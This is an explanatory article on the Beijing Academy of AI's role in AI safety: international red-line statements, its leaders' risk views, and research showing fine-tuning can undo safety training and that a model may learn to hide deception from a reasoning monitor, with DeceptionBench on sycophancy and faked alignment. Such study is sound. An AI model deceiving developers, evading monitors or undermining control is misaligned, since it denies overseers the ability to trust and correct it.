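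In June 2023 some of the best-known Western speakers on AI risk addressed a Chinese audience at the conference, several of them by video. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) reports that a deputy science minister and a deputy mayor spoke at the opening, and that the conference focused particularly on AI risk and ethics. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opened a forum on AI safety and alignment. He called AGI safety "one of the most important areas for us to find common ground", and proposed shared international standards and ways for countries to verify that others were developing AI safely, according to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023).

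Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, gave the closing talk. He thought superintelligence might arrive much sooner than he used to believe, and he was most afraid that it would become very good at deceiving people. He argued that a system that can deceive people can get them to act for it, so it doesn't need a body or weapons. He also knew of no case where something far less intelligent controlled something more intelligent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said AI could greatly improve life or destroy civilisation, and called on governments to regulate it.

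Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed. He said the field was nowhere near human-level intelligence and that future systems would be controllable because their designers would set their goals. Hinton's worry was that systems would outwit their designers, so much depends on whether anyone can set a goal reliably. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua also spoke. Like Hinton and LeCun, he has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Yao has since moved closer to Hinton's position. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him as warning that once large models are intelligent enough, "they will deceive people".

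Safety seems to have been less prominent three years later. Liu (2026), in *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*, counts 25 themed seminars over the two days in June 2026 and gives the main topics as AI agents, world models, robots and "AI self-evolution". Whitfield Diffie, a founder of modern cryptography, did speak about AI and security at the opening, and was optimistic about relations between humans and AI in a discussion with a BAAI security researcher. Andrew Barto, another Turing Award winner, described how reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, could lead to autonomous AI that improves itself. A news report doesn't list every seminar, so there may well have been some on safety. But self-improving AI was a main topic at BAAI's conference two years after BAAI's leaders had signed a statement that would put limits on it.

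### The Beijing red lines

The statement came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The first took place near Oxford in October 2023, and Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, signed its statement. The second took place on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the American non-profit FAR.AI, hosted it in Beijing in collaboration with BAAI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

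Twenty-four people signed, including Hinton, Yao, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, along with Zeng and the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying. Zhang, Huang and Wang Zhongyuan signed as leaders of BAAI. The list in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also includes the chief executive of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, but nobody from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

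IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines, which its signatories described as a list to build on:

- Replication and improvement: AI must not be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and also "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".
- Power seeking: AI must not "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
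- Weapons: AI must not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", nor breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: AI must not be capable of carrying out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- Deception: AI must not be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

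Three of these lines, on replication, cyberattacks and deception, cover what a system is able to do, even if it never does it, while the line on power seeking covers what it does. A developer can therefore cite a system's good behaviour as a defence under the power-seeking line, but not under the other three.

The line on replication requires both human approval and human assistance, and it can be hard to tell whether those conditions have been met. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to build a better version of itself, approves the project on Monday and goes on holiday. By Friday the agent has rewritten the training code, trained ten candidates and replaced itself with the best one. On a strict reading, the agent has crossed the line, because the engineer never approved that particular model and gave no help after Monday. A company that wants to automate its research will prefer a looser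 reading, in which approving the project is enough and supplying the instructions and computers counts as assistance.

Open weights are a further problem, and an awkward one for BAAI. A developer can try to stop a model from copying itself by guarding its private weights, but if the weights are public, an agent running on that model only has to download them and run them on a computer with enough memory. Whether it is "able to" copy itself then depends mostly on its computer skills and on who will let it use a server. A developer that publishes weights therefore can't rely on controlling access to stay behind this line. It has to show that the model lacks the skill to copy itself or would not use that skill.

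The signatories knew that the lines needed more work, and called for methods of measuring them before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing them. They also proposed ways to enforce the lines. Governments should immediately require developers to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, though the statement gives no figures. Developers should have to show convincingly, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems won't cross the lines. Countries would gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. AI developers and government funders should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

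On the second day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The organisers reported that officials "expressed enthusiasm", but did not name the officials or report any commitment. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China thought it notable that people from Zhipu and ByteDance had signed, but pointed out that the statement committed neither company to any concrete safety measure. The statement did not commit BAAI to any either.

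### Venice, Shanghai and London

The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the IDAIS dialogue in Venice in September 2024, proposed that developers demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those agreed in Beijing. It also proposed agreements for handling AI emergencies and more research into verifying safety claims. Zhang and Wang signed for BAAI, but Huang did not sign.

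In Shanghai in July 2025, the discussion moved from what AI might do to what it was already doing. The signatories wrote that some systems had shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They called for red lines that an international body could help verify. Nobody from BAAI signed this time. The local partners were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which may fully explain why. The meeting came four months after the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, but there is no evidence that the listing kept BAAI away.

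The fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, dealt with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the declaration warned that within a year, groups with minimal technical skill would have access to some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. If that is right, the Beijing line on cyberattacks is the one at most immediate risk of being crossed. Tsinghua's partial list of signatories includes Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, but no one from BAAI.

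In March 2025, BAAI responded to the Entity List decision by pointing to its part in international safety talks. It did have a record of taking part in these dialogues, mostly from 2024.

### Zhang, Huang and Wang

Zhang Hongjiang has given the plainest warnings of the three. At a panel in Beijing later in March 2024, he said he had heard that 95 per cent of research and development spending on nuclear power equipment went into safety. Shouldn't 10 or 15 per cent of AI spending then go into safety, he asked, "because this technology may also lead to human extinction"? The remark appears in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, translated by Bit Wise (2024). He also said that every AI model should have to pass safety certification before release.

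The nuclear figure is second-hand, from a closed-door meeting. Zhang proposed a much smaller share for safety than the Beijing statement he had just signed. On a research budget of 300 million yuan, the statement calls for at least 100 million for safety, while his proposal would provide 30 to 45 million. He may have chosen a figure that he thought companies could accept. Even so, AI Safety in China called these probably his strongest public remarks on the subject so far. He was still worried in December 2025, when he told an interviewer that models trained to earn rewards might learn to lie. He also expected superintelligence to eliminate work, unlike earlier technologies, which had created new jobs as they destroyed old ones (zhangxinyue, 2025, *World Models Are Now a Strategic Battleground, Says Zhang Hongjiang*).

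Huang Tiejun has thought about the subject for longer, and his views are harder to reconcile. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces them to a 2015 article in which he expected machines to match or surpass the human brain and was mostly hopeful, though he allowed that people might meet "angels or devils". In 2021 he and six colleagues wrote a paper on the dangers of AGI. They named three sources of risk: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine "consciousness" that escapes control. Logogram finds the paper muddled, partly because it treats consciousness as a danger in one place and as something to develop in another.

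Two years later Huang signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, that called for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. By mid-2025 he preferred speeding up defences to slowing development. He said there was no point in blunting a spear because it was too sharp, and that people should build stronger shields. He has also said the world should invest as much in dealing with the risks as in development, though he doubted this would happen. That would be more than the one-third share in the Beijing statement.

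In his 2026 interview with the Chinese science platform The Intellectual, published in English by Geopolitechs, Huang said that AGI in a broad sense already exists and argued that people do not need to understand how AI works before they build it. The Wright brothers flew before aerodynamics was mature, and he thinks a science of AI can only follow once the systems exist. This is a good argument about how inventions happen, but it is less reassuring about safety, because a failed early aeroplane endangered only a few people and his own 2021 paper had described models that nobody can interpret as a source of danger.

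Huang's position doesn't strictly contradict the red lines he signed. Developers could meet their burden of proof with rigorous tests, and engineers can test a system without understanding it, as they did with early aircraft. But in the same interview he said that any finite measurement gives only a small window into intelligence. If so, passing a set of tests would prove less than the signatories want.

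Wang Zhongyuan, who runs the institute day to day, has said less publicly about risk. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists him as a signatory of both the Beijing and Venice statements. Huang believes that next-token prediction is the only approach that can handle every kind of data, and that the job now is to scale it up with more data and computing power. Wang is more cautious about the technology and has stressed how much research world models still need. Like Huang, Zhang thinks scaling has further to go, but he says it brings smaller gains than it did a few years ago, and he thinks other designs may yet compete with the one behind today's large models.

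## BAAI's own safety research and testing

BAAI's best-documented safety research is about why a language model's safety training is so easy to undo. This matters because BAAI publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download a model and train it further.

Yang Yaodong is the senior figure in this research. He is an assistant professor at Peking University and BAAI's chief scientist for large language model (LLM) safety, according to the Berggruen Institute's profile *Yaodong Yang*. The profile credits him with leading alignment work on Baichuan2, from the start-up Baichuan AI, and on models from Pengcheng Lab and Hong Kong, but doesn't mention any of BAAI's own models.

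Dai Juntao, who often publishes with Yang, was a researcher at BAAI's "LLM Safety Center" in April 2025, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Juntao DAI* (2025). It isn't clear how many other people work at the centre. Judging by its name, its work is narrower and more technical than that of the ethics and safety centre Zeng Yi used to run.

### Why safety training comes undone

Developers usually train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text, good and bad. In alignment training, developers use far fewer examples to teach it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Researchers already knew that a little further training (fine-tuning) could make an aligned model unsafe again, sometimes even when the new examples were harmless. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to explain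 why.

Eight of the ten authors list only Peking University as their affiliation. Yang and Dai also list BAAI, so the institute can claim some of the credit. Ji and colleagues won a Best Paper award for the work at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology.

They attribute this to elasticity, their term for a model's tendency to retain most strongly what it learned from the most data. The theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well needs fewer bits to store it. A lower compression rate on a dataset therefore means the model fits that dataset better.

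Suppose D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a still smaller set for fine-tuning. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. When l is small, the theorem is

dγ₂/dl = Θ(−k · dγ₁/dl)

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the compression rates on D₁ and D₂, adjusted to make them comparable, and Θ means that the two sides match up to a constant factor. As the fine-tuning data grow, γ₂ rises and γ₁ falls, so the model fits the alignment data worse and the pretraining data slightly better. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger, the first change is roughly 1,000 times as fast as the second. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end: when someone pulls on them, the weaker spring stretches more.

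The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem, because the proof relies on two simplifying assumptions. It treats the model as if it had learned all three datasets together, while in practice the stages come one after another. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which the researchers call its main theoretical limitation.

In the first experiment, the team fine-tuned three Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved three snapshots of each during training. They then trained later snapshots on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones. Training later snapshots on earlier answers produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, while the largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229. A lower error could also mean that the earlier snapshots' answers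 were easier to predict, so this is fairly weak evidence that models resist alignment.

In the second experiment, which is closer to the practical worry, the team trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. One version used positive and negative film reviews, and another used safe and unsafe answers to questions. Models trained on more good examples scored better at first, but got worse faster once the bad examples began and ended up below the models trained on fewer. After the steep early drop, the decline levelled off, which fits the idea that the models were returning to what they had learned in pretraining.

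The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. If that trend continues, safety training will be easier to remove from the most capable open models than from weak ones. But the team compared only three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen, up to 7 billion parameters, and three stages of pretraining for TinyLlama, a small model, so the trend may not hold for models with trillions of parameters. The team also did not track elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment because of the cost.

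One remedy they suggest is to clean the pretraining data so that the model has less bad behaviour to return to, though they note that this is expensive.

### Teaching a model to check its own reasoning

Yang and Dai also worked on deception, the subject of one of the red lines that BAAI's leaders signed in 2024. The resulting paper, *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), lists Peking University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology as its institutions, but not BAAI. It shows what BAAI's safety scientists work on but shouldn't count as the institute's own research.

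Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. A developer can have a second model read this reasoning and penalise any sign of deception, but the first model may then learn to write innocent-looking reasoning that hides its deception. Ji, Chen and colleagues instead trained a model to comment on its own reasoning.

To make the training examples, the researchers collected samples of a model's reasoning and had another model judge whether each was unsafe and explain why. They then generated a safer answer, and people corrected the labels and explanations. A model trained on these examples produces its reasoning, then a comment on that reasoning, and finally an answer. In a further round of training, it receives a reward for a good answer and a penalty if its comment reports deception.

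The team built DeceptionBench, a test with five categories, including sycophancy and pretending to be aligned. It first uses neutral questions to find out what a model is inclined to do, then gives the model a goal and checks whether its reasoning and actions still agree. Self-monitoring reduced deceptive behaviour by 43.8 per cent on average compared with ordinary written reasoning, without making the models less accurate at their tasks.

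That improvement is useful but far too small to prove that a system can't consistently mislead its developers. The method also has a weakness, since a model that loses reward whenever it reports its own deception could learn to stop reporting it. The team found fewer disguised thoughts with self-monitoring than with a weak outside judge, which is encouraging, but a more capable model might be better at disguising them.

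The paper's formal definition of deception is also too broad. It classifies a model as deceptive if its assigned goal leads it to act differently from how its own preferences would. This would include a model that openly follows an instruction it would not have chosen, much as an honest employee does. DeceptionBench is more sensible than the definition because it also checks whether the model's reasoning matches its actions.

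### FlagSafe and FlagEval

In May 2026 BAAI released FlagSafe, a platform for research on the security of large models. Its partners include Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two other Beijing universities and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026).

FlagSafe brings together three kinds of projects. "Red team" projects attack models to find their weaknesses, and "blue team" projects develop defences. "White box" projects, which require access to a model's parameters, examine its internals to explain its behaviour.

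Taibo's notice includes no project names or results, so FlagSafe is better evidence of BAAI's intentions than of its achievements. Yang's research suggests that fine-tuning the model on a few hundred harmful examples would be a hard test for any defence on the platform.

BAAI also runs FlagEval, a platform for testing and comparing large models. It is unclear what share of its tests concern safety, and a single test can measure both ability and danger. For example, a high score on a test of hacking skill would be a reason for more caution about releasing the model.

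### Safety in BAAI's model releases

The main published results for Emu3.5 measure the quality of its pictures, edits and illustrated stories. They don't cover basic safety questions, such as whether the model will make fake photographs of real people or forge documents. Forgery is more of a concern because Emu3.5 is good at putting legible text into pictures. For RoboBrain, which plans a robot's actions, the most important safety question is whether it would avoid a plan that could injure someone.

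None of this brings Emu3.5 close to the red lines on weapons or cyberattacks. It mainly generates images, and a criminal seeking help with hacking would choose one of the much stronger coding models that are free to download. BAAI therefore has less need for detailed rules on catastrophic risk than a company building the largest language models.

Even so, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is also state-backed, has gone further in public. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework for monitoring and managing the risks of the most advanced models. They also published results from their own risk evaluations, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. It is unclear whether BAAI has a comparable framework, or any threshold at which it would withhold a model.

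It is also unclear whether BAAI has signed the Chinese AI industry's safety commitments, which are named after the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Developers restated the commitments in 2025 with slightly more emphasis on preventing extreme risks, though AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing. A signature would be modest evidence of safety work in any case, because AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that had earlier signed separate international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them.

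### BAAI among China's safety bodies

BAAI belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Chinese institutions launched it in February 2025 around the AI summit in Paris, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported. (MIRI gives the date as June, which is when Carnegie published its study of the association.)

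In Chinese, the association is called a research network, which is probably the more accurate description. Tsinghua University is its hub, and BAAI is one of several participating institutions. The association's leading scientists include Zeng Yi, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua. It is unclear what membership requires of BAAI, and there is no good reason to assume that BAAI must submit models for testing.

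Beijing now has other bodies that do the kind of work BAAI's ethics centre began in 2019. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), where Zeng became founding dean, says it works on risk monitoring, evaluation and safeguards, and is building "Safe AI Foundational Models". The city also has a key laboratory for AI safety and "superalignment", the problem of aligning AI that is more capable than people. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation leads it, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners, according to the Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*.

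BAAI does not seem to have a leading role in official safety work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists the leaders of an AI safety group that first met in March 2026, and none is from BAAI. The chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the four vice-chairs come from state technical and security bodies.

### Whether open release is safe

BAAI may contribute most to outside safety testing by regularly publishing model weights. With the weights, researchers can repeat a test on exactly the same model, examine its internals and find out how easily its safeguards can be removed. Researchers who can use a model only through its developer's website see just its answers, and the developer can change the model or cut off access.

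In their research on elasticity, Ji, Wang and colleagues used open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. They could study the effect of more pretraining data only because TinyLlama's developers had released versions from different stages of training. They could not have run these experiments on a closed model without its developer's help.

But their findings are also the best argument against releasing weights. A developer who finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can correct it or switch the model off. Once the weights are published, the developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune away its safety training, and the experiments suggest that this may take far fewer examples than the training did. The paper calls open release "a double-edged sword" and warns that better methods of reversing alignment would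 make misuse much easier.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* noted in September 2026 that the developer of GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, had chosen a staged release that year. This can give testers time to find problems before everyone has a copy, but it only delays the point at which the developer can no longer take the model back.

The case for openness looks stronger for the models BAAI has released so far. A search model such as BGE gives an attacker very little help, and withholding Aquila now would achieve nothing when far more capable models are available. That case would weaken if BAAI released a system that was unusually good at something dangerous, and BAAI would have to find that out before publishing the weights.
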